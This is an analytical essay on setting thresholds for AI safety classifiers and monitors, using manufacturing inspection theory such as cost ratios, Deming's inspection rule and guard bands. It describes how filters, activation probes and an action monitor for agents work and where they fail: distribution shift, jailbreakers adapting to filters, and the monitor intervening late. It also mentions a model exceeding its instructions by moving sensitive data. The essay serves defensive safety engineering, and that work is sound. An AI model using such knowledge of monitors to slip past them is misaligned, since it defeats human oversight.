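# Setting decision thresholds for AI safety classifiers with the methods of manufacturing inspection

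## How a score becomes a decision, on a production line and in a safety filter

A safety classifier is a program that scores each exchange with an AI model (a user's prompt and the model's answer) by how likely it is to be harmful. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run these classifiers on traffic to their strongest models, in large part to keep people from getting help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Someone has to pick a cut-off, and the company's software then blocks, reroutes or sends for review any exchange that scores at or above it. A high cut-off lets some harmful exchanges through, but a low one stops many students and vaccine researchers.

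Factories have long had the same problem. An inspector who checks a weld with ultrasound also gets a number only loosely related to whether the weld is sound, so she scraps some sound parts or ships some cracked ones. Inspection engineers have methods for weighing the two mistakes against each other, allowing for instrument error, demonstrating a detection rate before relying on it, auditing the parts that passed, and noticing when the process drifts. A developer choosing a threshold for an AI safeguard could borrow any of these methods, but some carry over much better than others because they rest on different assumptions.

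### Two errors and the rates that measure them

On a production line and in a safety filter, the *score* is the number an instrument or classifier gives an item, and a higher score means the item is more likely to be defective or harmful. The *threshold* is the score at or above which an item counts as bad. A *flag* is the decision to count an item as bad, regardless of what happens to the item afterward. A bad item that passes inspection is an *escape*, and a good item that is flagged is a *false alarm*.

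*Recall* is the share of bad (harmful or defective) items that the inspection flags. The *false alarm rate*, which inspection texts call the false call rate, is the share of good (harmless or sound) items that it flags. Each is calculated within one group, so neither changes just because bad items become more common. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are bad. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are bad, and it depends on the other three.

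These measures are easy to confuse, partly because companies often publish a different one. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an account of Anthropic's classifiers, reports a flag rate. Over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries in a shadow deployment, where the classifier scored live traffic without acting on it. A flag rate includes both catches and false alarms. When harm is very rare, it nearly equals the false alarm rate, but it can't be used to calculate recall.

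Lowering the threshold can only add flags. New flags on bad items raise recall, and new flags on good items raise the false alarm rate. As long as the scores of good and bad items overlap, moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other, so improving both requires a better instrument.

A similar trade-off appears in outside tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, gives the results of BioTIER, a test that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran on two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused and allowed 99% of the benign ones. The newer GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%. Recall rose by about 17 points, while the false alarm rate on this test rose from 1% to 4.7%. Both the model and its safeguards changed, so this isn't a clean example of moving one threshold, but the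 effect on harmless users looks much the same.

### Three ways to inspect a product

Sorting means measuring every item and passing or rejecting each one individually. A gauge measures the diameter of a shaft, the specification gives a limit, and any shaft that measures over the limit goes in the reject bin. The main problem is that the gauge's reading differs a little from the true diameter, so shafts near the limit can be wrongly passed or rejected.

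In lot sampling, an inspector tests a sample of items from a batch, or lot, and accepts the whole lot if no more than a set number fail. The two possible errors are named for who bears them. The *producer's risk* is the probability of rejecting a good lot, and the *consumer's risk* is the probability of accepting a bad one. *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for US military testers, defines "good" and "bad" by having the planner choose a defect rate that should pass and a higher one that should fail. If those rates are 10% and 20%, and each risk is capped at 10%, the plan requires 86 tests and allows up to 12 failures.

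The number of failures allowed works like a threshold. If the budget covers only 50 tests and the lot passes with up to 6 failures, Truett puts the consumer's risk at 10.3% and the producer's at 23%. Allowing a seventh failure raises the consumer's risk to 19% and lowers the producer's to 12.2%. More testing can reduce both risks, just as a better classifier lowers both error rates.

Nondestructive testing uses ultrasound, X-rays or electric currents to look for cracks and other flaws without damaging the part. It is the closest of the three to what an AI classifier does. The height of the signal depends on the crack's size and angle, the surface of the part and the operator's technique. The inspector reports a crack when the signal crosses a threshold. Big cracks are easier to find than small ones, so a single figure for recall would be misleading. Engineers instead plot recall against flaw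 size and call the curve the *probability of detection*, or POD.

### What AI companies inspect, and what a flag sets off

AI companies mostly sort, meaning that software scores each exchange individually. The software's inputs vary a good deal, and so do the responses to a flag. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists responses ranging from changing or blocking an answer to ending the session, calling in a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting the police.

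The most familiar safeguard is a language model that reads prompts and answers. A developer can ask a general-purpose model whether a text is harmful or train a model for the task, which takes longer but, according to the Frontier Model Forum, often costs less to run. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues describe read each answer together with its prompt, because an answer can look harmless without the question. They score the answer repeatedly as it is generated.

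When a classifier like this flags an exchange, the user often gets no answer or only part of one, but can also get a weaker answer. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that a broad and sometimes comical range of biology questions sends users of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to an older model, Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. This causes friction for harmless users, so ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex let them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

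Probes skip the text and read the model's activations, the internal numbers a model computes on the way to each word. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w·a + b)

*a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are the values the probe learned in training, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it adds about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

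A probe gives a new score at every token, so a long answer has hundreds of chances to cross the threshold, and one crossing is enough to flag it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over recent tokens, which keeps a single odd word from stopping a harmless answer. In OpenAI's version, a flag from the probe pauses the text on its way to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

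Some misuse is hard to see in any single exchange, so companies run offline monitors over past traffic. OpenAI uses automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. An account that reaches a set level of risk may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. The item under inspection is now the account, and the consequences range from extra monitoring or stricter blocking to a ban. The harmful answer has already gone out by then, but the company has a chance to stop the next one. Offline monitoring also reveals blind spots in the live classifiers, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, though it somewhat reduces users' privacy.

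The last kind of safeguard watches the model's own behaviour. Since releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI has monitored the model's use outside the company with a system that reads its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and its actions. The monitor looks for signs that the model is going beyond its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without authorisation. It runs alongside the agent, so harmful actions can happen before it intervenes, as OpenAI acknowledges. A severe flag can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that in ChatGPT or Codex the user may then be able to review the action and let the task continue, whereas a task run through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, stops. For some API requests, the monitor cannot connect the steps into one conversation and can only alert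 the customer. OpenAI expects its checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

### A worked example

This example uses a hypothetical filter, and all its numbers are invented. The filter scores 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, so the base rate is 1 in 100,000. The scores of harmless exchanges follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The scores of harmful exchanges follow N(4,1), the same curve shifted up by four standard deviations. This is a good classifier, because a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.8% of the time.

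With the threshold at 3.29, about 0.05% of the harmless curve lies above it. This is the false alarm rate, and it is close to the flag rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment. The recall is the share of the harmful curve above the threshold, about 76%. Each day the filter produces about 5,010 false alarms, 76 catches and 24 escapes. Only 76 of the 5,086 flags are correct, a precision of 1.5%.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Catches | Escapes | Precision |
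|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2.3% | 227,500 | 98 | 2 | 0.04% |
| 3.00 | 0.13% | 13,500 | 84 | 16 | 0.6% |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 5,010 | 76 | 24 | 1.5% |
| 4.00 | 0.003% | 317 | 50 | 50 | 14% |
| 5.00 | 0.00003% | 3 | 16 | 84 | 85% |

Companies do adjust their filters after launch. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to block dual-use work (work with both peaceful and harmful applications) in fields like virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If the invented filter had to cut its flags by 85% by raising the threshold alone, the threshold would rise to about 3.81 and recall would drop from 76% to 58%. Anthropic may have lost much less recall than that, since a developer can also retrain a classifier or narrow the list of blocked topics, so we can't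 tell how much recall fell from the number of blocks alone.

### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

It seems odd that a classifier this good should be wrong about more than 98 flags in every 100. The explanation is a short piece of arithmetic. Write *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false alarm rate. Then

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

or, as a ratio of catches to false alarms,

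catches : false alarms = b/(1 − b) × R/F

In the example, *R/F* is about 1,520, so a harmful exchange is about 1,520 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. But there are about 100,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so the filter raises about 66 false alarms (100,000 / 1,520) for each harmful exchange it catches. To reduce that to one false alarm per catch at the same recall, the filter would need a false alarm rate of about 0.00076%, some 66 times lower.

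Precision can also change with the proportion of exchanges that are harmful, even if the classifier stays the same. At the same threshold, the filter would have a precision of 60% if 1 exchange in 1,000 were harmful, and 94% if 1 in 100 were. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, its precision would be 99.9%, so a developer who saw only that figure would overestimate the filter's precision in deployment.

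OpenAI tested its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 on a mix of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigators and synthetic examples, and found a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. Those figures would apply to live traffic if the harmful examples in the set were like the harmful exchanges that users send. A precision figure from the same set would not apply to live traffic, because the people who built the set chose its base rate.

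Real base rates are hard to find. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final answers for past ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. Serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon are presumably much rarer than harassment, so the example's rate of 1 in 100,000 is more likely too high than too low. Rare harms are also harder to measure accurately. OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may lack precision for uncommon behaviours. If a labeller wrongly marked just 5 harmless turns in 100,000 as harassment, those errors would make up more than half of the estimate.

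How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. At a threshold of 3.29, the invented filter interrupts about 1 harmless exchange in 2,000, and most people will probably tolerate that if the filter only switches them to a weaker model. If a human reviewer spends five minutes on every flag, the company needs more than 420 hours of review a day to find 76 harmful exchanges. An automatic ban after one flag would be indefensible, because nearly all flagged exchanges are harmless.

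### What the comparison has to show

A safety filter resembles a weld inspector, but the inspector's methods won't necessarily work on the filter, because each method rests on assumptions about the items and where the defects come from. For example, Truett states that lot sampling applies only to a task that someone performs repeatedly under the same conditions, because all the samples have to come from the same population.

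AI traffic does not obviously meet that condition. Cunningham and colleagues set one classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the classifier refused 0.038%, less than two-fifths of the intended rate. The gap came from a *distribution shift*, a difference between the items a classifier was tested on and the items it now receives. We can't tell from this figure whether recall changed too.

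Other assumptions also look doubtful for safety filters. Shafts are sorted against a drawing that fixes what counts as a bad one, whereas "harmful" is defined by company policy, which can change. For example, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, that model's safeguards aim to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's but now allow some searching for software vulnerabilities. A POD curve requires flaws of known size, and there is no agreed measure of the size of a harmful request. People who write jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards) also study the filter, while cracks do not adapt to an ultrasound probe. A developer who wants to borrow an inspection method therefore has to find out which of these assumptions the method needs and whether they hold for the filter's traffic.

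## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

The most direct way to choose a threshold is to assign a cost to each kind of error and pick the threshold with the lowest total cost. Working out how uncertain a measurement is takes technical skill, but Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, call the choice of a rule for accepting and rejecting products "a business decision that involves cost considerations". The method needs the two costs and a base rate, and an AI company may not have a good figure for any of them. The calculation is still useful because anyone can also run it backwards to find the costs that would justify a given threshold.

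### Deriving the rule

Write C_FA for the cost of a false alarm and C_miss for the cost of a miss (an escape). With *b*, *R* and *F* for the base rate, recall and false alarm rate as before, the average cost per exchange is

cost = b(1 − R)·C_miss + (1 − b)F·C_FA

Each term is the frequency of an error multiplied by its cost. Correct decisions have zero cost here, and the cost of running the classifier is added later.

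To find the cheapest threshold, take one exchange at a time. Suppose that exchanges with a certain score have probability *p* of being harmful. Passing one costs p·C_miss on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)·C_FA. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)·C_FA is less than p·C_miss, which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The total expected loss is the sum of the expected losses from each decision, so a filter that chooses the option with the smaller expected loss every time also minimizes the total. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag anything with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 1 in 1,000.

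*StateComp* (2026) applies the same rule to deciding when an AI agent should compress its history. It also shows that a wrong decision increases the expected loss by (C_FA + C_miss) times the distance between *p* and the break-even probability. A threshold that is slightly off therefore does little damage, because it causes wrong decisions only on borderline exchanges.

Most classifiers produce a score and not a probability, so it helps to rewrite the rule. Let f₁(s) be how common the score *s* is among harmful exchanges and f₀(s) how common it is among harmless ones. Their ratio, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strongly the score points to harm. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an exchange is harmful are the base-rate odds times this ratio, so the filter should flag when

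f₁(s)/f₀(s) > (1 − b)/b × C_FA/C_miss

The left side depends on the classifier, and the right side depends on the traffic and the costs of the two errors. If harm becomes ten times rarer and the costs stay the same, the evidence needed for a flag increases tenfold.

In the worked example the likelihood ratio at score *s* is e^(4s − 8), and there are 99,999 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. The cheapest threshold is therefore

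t = 2 + ¼ ln(99,999 × C_FA/C_miss)

Each tenfold rise in the cost ratio C_miss/C_FA lowers the threshold by about 0.58.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Escapes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.88 | 0.00005% | 5 | 81 |
| 100 | 3.73 | 0.01% | 970 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 3.15 | 0.08% | 8,100 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 2.58 | 0.5% | 50,000 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 2.00 | 2.3% | 227,500 | 2 |
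| 1,000,000 | 1.42 | 7.7% | 772,000 | 0.5 |

If a miss is as bad as a million false alarms, the best threshold for this filter flags about 1 in 13 harmless exchanges. How many false alarms are as bad as one miss also depends on what a flag does to the user. Switching someone to a weaker model does less harm than banning them, and a less harmful false alarm justifies a lower threshold.

### Scores that only look like probabilities

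Many classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, but this score often shouldn't be compared directly with the break-even probability, because it can greatly overstate the probability of harm when harmful exchanges are rarer in real traffic than in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it gives an exchange a score of 0.99. On the training mix, that means odds of 99 to 1 that the exchange is harmful. In traffic where 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 99,999, or a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

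*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) studies defences against documents that an attacker plants for a language model to retrieve. It sets a threshold from the cost ratio. One of the assumptions it lists for this method is that the scores are true probabilities at the base rate where the filter runs. It calls this assumption "the one that fails", because developers calibrate the scorer at one base rate and deploy it at another.

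*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested a rule that hands a support ticket to a person when the model's confidence falls below the break-even point. With prompted language models, the fixed rule handed over every ticket in seven of the set-ups. Thresholds chosen on labelled examples did better, reducing the modelled cost for all four trained classifiers. A developer can do the same for a safety filter by trying each threshold on labelled exchanges and adding up the resulting costs. This still requires a base rate, because the harmful and harmless examples must be weighted to match their shares of live traffic.

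### Whether to inspect at all

Before choosing a threshold, a factory has to decide whether inspection is worth the money. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a simple rule for parts arriving from a supplier. As set out by Deming (1989), in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of his book *Out of the Crisis*, it compares the share of defective parts with a ratio of two costs. k₁ is the cost of inspecting one part. k₂ is the cost of letting a defective part through, which means taking the finished product apart, repairing it and testing it again. The factory should

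- inspect every part if the defect rate is above k₁/k₂
- inspect none if the defect rate is below k₁/k₂

Inspecting a part costs k₁, and skipping the inspection costs k₂ times the defect rate on average. The factory has to replace a bad part either way, so the replacement cost cancels. Inspecting half the parts costs the average of inspecting all of them and inspecting none, which can't be less than the cheaper of those two options. The argument depends on defects arriving at random at a steady rate. Deming points out that a sample from a lot then carries no information about the rest of the lot, so a sampling plan can't improve on the cheaper option.

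In one of Deming's cases, a television maker spent 30 cents testing each incoming circuit. About 1.5 circuits in 10,000 were bad, and replacing one later cost $30. The break-even defect rate was 1%, far above the actual rate, so the company was wasting about 29.6 cents on each circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 of them, nearly a tenth of the cost of making the set. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) suggests teaching the rule with playing cards. Students deal fifteen cards and treat clubs as defective. If a check costs $1 and a repair costs $10, checking every card costs about $20 on average and checking none costs about $42. If a check costs $2 and a repair costs $5, checking none is cheaper.

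Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every defect and rejects no good items. This assumption matters in another of his examples, where checking a bank transaction costs 25 cents, correcting an error later costs $500, and at least 1 transaction in 1,000 has an error. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 2,000, so Deming recommends checking every transaction. But he also notes that a checker may find only half of the errors. In that case, at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a check saves an average of 0.001 × ½ × $500, or 25 cents, so it only breaks even.

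A safety filter misses things too, and it also raises false alarms. If *c* is the cost of scoring one exchange, running the filter beats having no filter when

b·R·C_miss > c + (1 − b)F·C_FA

This reduces to Deming's rule when inspection is perfect (R = 1 and F = 0). Suppose that scoring an exchange in the worked example costs a hundredth of a cent and a false alarm costs $1. At a threshold of 3.29, scoring costs $1,000 a day, false alarms cost $5,010 a day, and the filter catches 76 harmful exchanges a day. The filter pays for itself if a miss costs more than about $79.

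The steady defect rate is harder to assume for AI traffic. Deming passes on Joyce Orsini's rules for what he calls a state of chaos, where nobody can predict the quality of the next lot. Under these rules, an inspector checks every part if letting a defect through costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and checks none if it costs less than 10 times as much. In between, the inspector tests 200 parts and checks the rest of the lot only if one of them is bad. For a filter against bioweapons help, a miss surely costs far more than 1,000 times the fraction of a cent of computing needed to score an exchange, so a company can justify scoring every exchange without knowing the base rate.

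By contrast, if human review costs $5 per exchange and 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, reviewing every exchange makes sense only if a miss costs more than $500,000, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

### The price inside a false alarm budget

AI companies often start from the false alarm rate, as Anthropic did with its 0.1% target on WildChat. A budget like this seems to avoid the question of what a miss costs, but anyone who knows the base rate and the likelihood ratio at the threshold can work out the answer it implies:

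C_miss/C_FA = (1 − b)/b ÷ likelihood ratio at the threshold

In the worked example, a false alarm rate of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.09, where the likelihood ratio is about 78. This implies that one miss is as bad as 99,999/78, or about 1,280, false alarms. At a rate of 0.05%, the threshold is 3.29, the likelihood ratio is about 174, and one miss is as bad as about 570 false alarms. A manager who halves the false alarm budget to please users therefore more than halves the weight given to missed harm, perhaps without anyone mentioning harm. Any fixed false alarm budget implies such a weight, whether or not the people who set it had one in mind.

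The figure of 570 is the ratio of false alarms to catches among exchanges that score right at the threshold, where the company is indifferent between flagging and not flagging. It is much higher than the filter's average of 66 false alarms per catch because the average covers all flags, including exchanges that score far above the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 3.29 to 3.09 adds about 5,000 false alarms a day and between five and six catches, or roughly 870 false alarms for each extra catch. A company that chooses not to lower it is treating a miss as less serious than 870 false alarms. The average of 66 is relevant to Deming's question of whether the filter, set at 3.29, is better than no filter.

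The number of false alarms that a budget treats as equal to one miss is only as accurate as the base rate used to calculate it. If only 1 exchange in a million were harmful, the 0.05% budget would treat a miss as being as bad as about 5,700 false alarms. An outsider's estimate of the base rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Still, even a rough calculation can show that a budget doesn't match someone's view of how bad the two errors are. Someone who believes that a miss is as bad as a million false alarms could accept the 0.05% budget for this filter only if about 1 exchange in 174 million were harmful, or one every two and a half weeks at 10 million exchanges a day.

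Other common methods of setting a threshold also imply how many false alarms a miss counts as. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), on classifiers that guard language models, sets one threshold by the Youden index, which maximises recall minus the false alarm rate. This picks the score where the likelihood ratio is 1, so a miss counts as much as (1 − b)/b false alarms, where b is the harmful share of the data. On a test set that is half harmful, a miss counts the same as one false alarm. In the worked example it counts as much as 99,999 false alarms, and the filter flags 2.3% of harmless traffic.

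The same work also gives a pessimistic threshold, the lowest score of any known harmful example, which guarantees no misses on that set. With 1,000 harmful examples from the invented filter, this threshold would typically be around 0.8. More than a fifth of harmless traffic scores higher than that, and using the threshold implies that one miss is as bad as over 10 million false alarms. Collecting more examples would tend to lower the threshold further, but the number of examples collected is a poor reason to change how heavily a miss is weighed against a false alarm.

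### Prices recovered from decisions

A language model's yes-or-no answers also imply a relative cost for misses and false alarms. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured this for emergency triage in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. In triage, a miss is an emergency that the model doesn't send to hospital, and a false alarm is an unnecessary trip. For each written case, they asked a model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, whether the patient should go to hospital. They then fitted a curve relating the decisions to the probabilities and found the probability at which the model switches from no to yes. A model that switches at about 9% is acting as though a missed emergency costs ten times as much as an unnecessary trip.

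Yamin and colleagues started with ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that, in an earlier test, caught only about 48% of the 64 clear emergencies and unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other 512 cases to hospital. A lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain these results, because GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, ranked the cases well. It gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability of being an emergency than a randomly chosen non-emergency at least 95% of the time. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half.

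Moving a threshold along a fixed trade-off should add false alarms, but unnecessary referrals did not go up, so the cost ratio can't be the whole explanation. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false alarm rate, and suggest that it may not have followed any single cost ratio. They couldn't rerun the service because that version is no longer public.

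The wider results bear more directly on safety filters, since some developers ask a general-purpose model whether a text is harmful. Across 18 combinations of model and reasoning level, the implicit cost ratios ranged from a moderate to a strong preference for avoiding missed emergencies, and they shifted when the same model reasoned more or less. A developer who swaps in a newer model could therefore unintentionally change how heavily the filter weighs misses against false alarms. Stating the ratio in the prompt helped some models more than others. GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely when they reasoned first, Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, and the smallest models hardly moved without reasoning.

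These ratios assume that each model's own probabilities are accurate, but most of the models were poorly calibrated. A ratio of ten describes how the model turns its probabilities into decisions, and the actual trade-off for patients may be quite different. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could instead choose the cut-off from its own reviewed cases, which corrects for a model that consistently overestimates or underestimates risk.

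*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) starts from stated error costs and uses them to choose a monitor. In its invented deployment, a model drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses the wrong person. A miss costs $50, and a false alarm costs $0.42, about 30 seconds of a senior agent's time. The model makes the mistake in 2% of queries, so having no monitor costs $1,000 per 1,000 queries. The paper compares a monitor that reads the model's activations with two ways of combining it with a simple grammar check, flagging if either fires or only if both do. The activation monitor alone is cheapest, at $8.96 per 1,000 queries. Requiring both to fire costs more because the grammar check sometimes fails, which limits recall to 94%.

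The ranking holds for error rates from 0.5% to 10%. At 20%, flagging when either monitor fires becomes cheapest, because misses are common enough to justify more false alarms. Munigety also says that at much higher cost ratios it is best to require agreement, but this contradicts the cost formula in the same work. The comparison depends only on the odds of an error multiplied by the cost ratio, so going from 2% to 20% errors has the same effect as raising the price of a miss from $50 to about $612. A higher price must therefore also favour flagging when either monitor fires. The dollar figures are assumptions, and the test used GPT-2 small, a tiny and very old model on which the monitor worked almost perfectly. The lesson for real filters is that there may be no best monitor until someone has specified the costs and the base rate.

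### When a miss could be a catastrophe

A company can fairly easily estimate the cost of a misaddressed email, but it is much harder to estimate the cost of missing someone who is asking for help with a pathogen, and many people would call the attempt absurd or offensive. Even the founders of these methods doubted that errors could always be priced. Neyman and Pearson (1928) wrote that an investigator's reasons for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "can very rarely be expressed in numerical terms". Deming thought that a manufacturer's losses from dissatisfied customers could be enormous and were impossible to estimate. If manufacturers can't estimate those losses, an AI company is unlikely to be able to estimate the cost of an epidemic.

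I don't think this objection works against the rule itself, though it does rule out any precise use of it.

A company that sells a model has already accepted some chance of a miss, so it is acting as though the cost of a miss is finite. If that cost were infinite, the rule would flag every exchange, which would amount to withdrawing the model.

The cost of a miss should also be the average cost of one missed exchange, not the cost of a catastrophe, because most people who get a harmful answer will never manage to hurt anyone with it. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and that a missed exchange has a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to one. A miss then costs $1 million on average. If the chance is 1 in a billion, a miss costs $10,000. With false alarms at $1 each, the best false alarm rate in the worked example is 7.7% when a miss costs $1 million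 and 0.5% when it costs $10,000. Nobody can measure the chance that a missed exchange leads to a catastrophe well enough to choose between these two rates.

People who can't agree on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss may still agree on a range. Suppose everyone at a company accepts a figure between 1,000 and 100,000. The threshold for the invented filter should then lie between 3.15 and 2.00, which is a wide range but excludes the current setting of 3.29. If the company picks the threshold for the middle value, 10,000, and the true figure is 1,000 or 100,000, the total loss is about twice the lowest possible. If it stays at 3.29 and the true figure is 100,000, the loss is more than five times the lowest possible.

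Another option is to publish how the results change with the cost assigned to a miss. *DATUM* (2026), which tests a system for spatial reasoning with language models, plots the system's expected cost as a miss goes from counting as much as 1 manual review to as much as 200. The plot shows when having people check everything has a lower expected cost. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* varies its cost ratio from 1 to 20 and calls the ratio "a governance input". A plot for a bioweapons filter would need to cover a far wider range, probably several powers of ten.

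It seems right to treat the ratio as a matter of governance for safety filters, because the two errors hurt different people. False alarms lose the company money when users complain or leave. The victims of a missed attack would mostly be strangers, so a company that counted only its own losses would probably set the cost of a miss too low. A regulator could set the ratio instead, and even a crude one would help determine how much testing to require. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure if the harm rate to be detected is 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

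The best-known way to set a threshold without assigning costs to the errors is to cap the rate of one error and minimise the other. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compare the choice to deciding how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or free the guilty depends on the punishment and on the danger to the public, and they leave that balance to the investigator. They prove that, among all tests with the same false alarm rate, the one that catches the most flags whatever has a likelihood ratio above some cut-off. Minimising cost leads to the same kind of rule, so the two methods differ only in how someone picks the cut-off.

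*AERIC* (2026), a monitor that reads a model's internal states for signs of harmful dialogue, sets its threshold by capping flags at 5% or 10% of safe examples and then catching as much harm as it can within the first 16 tokens of the answer. On the model Qwen3-8B, the 5% cap caught 76.6% of the harmful calibration examples and the 10% cap caught 89.8%. This method doesn't determine which cap to use. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, the looser cap would be better only if a miss were more than about 390 times as bad as a false alarm.

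A cap on false alarms has a big practical advantage. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so a company can measure its false alarm rate closely without knowing the base rate of misuse or deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. But companies usually set the cap by how much annoyance users will tolerate, and for catastrophic misuse, false alarms matter less than misses. A sensible compromise is to run the filter on a cap, calculate how many false alarms it implicitly treats as equal to one miss over a range of plausible base rates, and loosen the cap if nobody at the company would defend that ratio in public.

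The company could also cap misses. Requiring the invented filter to catch 95% of harmful exchanges would put the threshold at 2.36, produce about 93,000 false alarms a day, and imply that a miss is about 24,000 times as bad as a false alarm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a related limit, a guardrail that acts on the probability that an answer leads to a harmful event. Setting that limit at 1% is the same as using the cost rule with a miss counted as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The paper leaves people to define the harmful event, and warns that the threshold needs separate analysis where declining to answer is itself risky. This could apply to a filter that blocks a doctor in an outbreak or an engineer patching a hospital's network, so the harm from false alarms may be hard to estimate too. A cap on misses is also much harder to check than a cap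 on false alarms, because the company needs enough realistic harmful examples to show that the filter catches 95% of them.

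## Allowing for measurement uncertainty: guard bands and safety margins

Every gauge reads a little high or a little low, so a part that measures just inside the limit may really be just outside it. Manufacturers who must avoid shipping such parts also reject those that measure just inside the limit, and they call this range of rejected readings a *guard band*. Anthropic does something similar with Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers block many requests that the company believes are harmless. It calls this a "safety margin". Both methods reject items that are probably good so that fewer bad ones pass. Engineers can calculate how wide a guard band needs to be, but Anthropic has published no such calculation for its margin.

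### A limit for the part and a limit for the reading

The standard reference is OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's edition of a guide that engineers know as JCGM 106. It uses two limits. The tolerance limit, *T*, applies to the part's true value, which nobody can observe directly. The acceptance limit, *A*, applies to the reading, so it does the job of a threshold. When the specification sets a maximum, the width of the guard band is

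w = T − A

Engineers usually make *w* a multiple of the standard uncertainty, *u*, which is the standard deviation of the true values the part could plausibly have, given its reading.

Suppose a drawing says that a dimension must not exceed 10, and the gauge has a standard uncertainty of 0.5. The manufacturer wants any part it accepts to have at most a 5% chance of being over the limit. On a bell curve, 5% of the area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so

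A = 10 − 1.645 × 0.5 = 9.18

If the gauge reads 9.18, the part has a 5% chance of being too big, and the chance is smaller at lower readings. With a gauge twice as precise, the manufacturer could accept readings up to 9.59 with the same maximum risk.

| Reading | Chance that the true value is over 10 | With the guard band | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.1% | accept | accept |
| 9.0 | 2.3% | accept | accept |
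| 9.18 | 5% | accept | accept |
| 9.5 | 16% | reject | accept |
| 10.0 | 50% | reject | accept |
| 10.5 | 84% | reject | reject |

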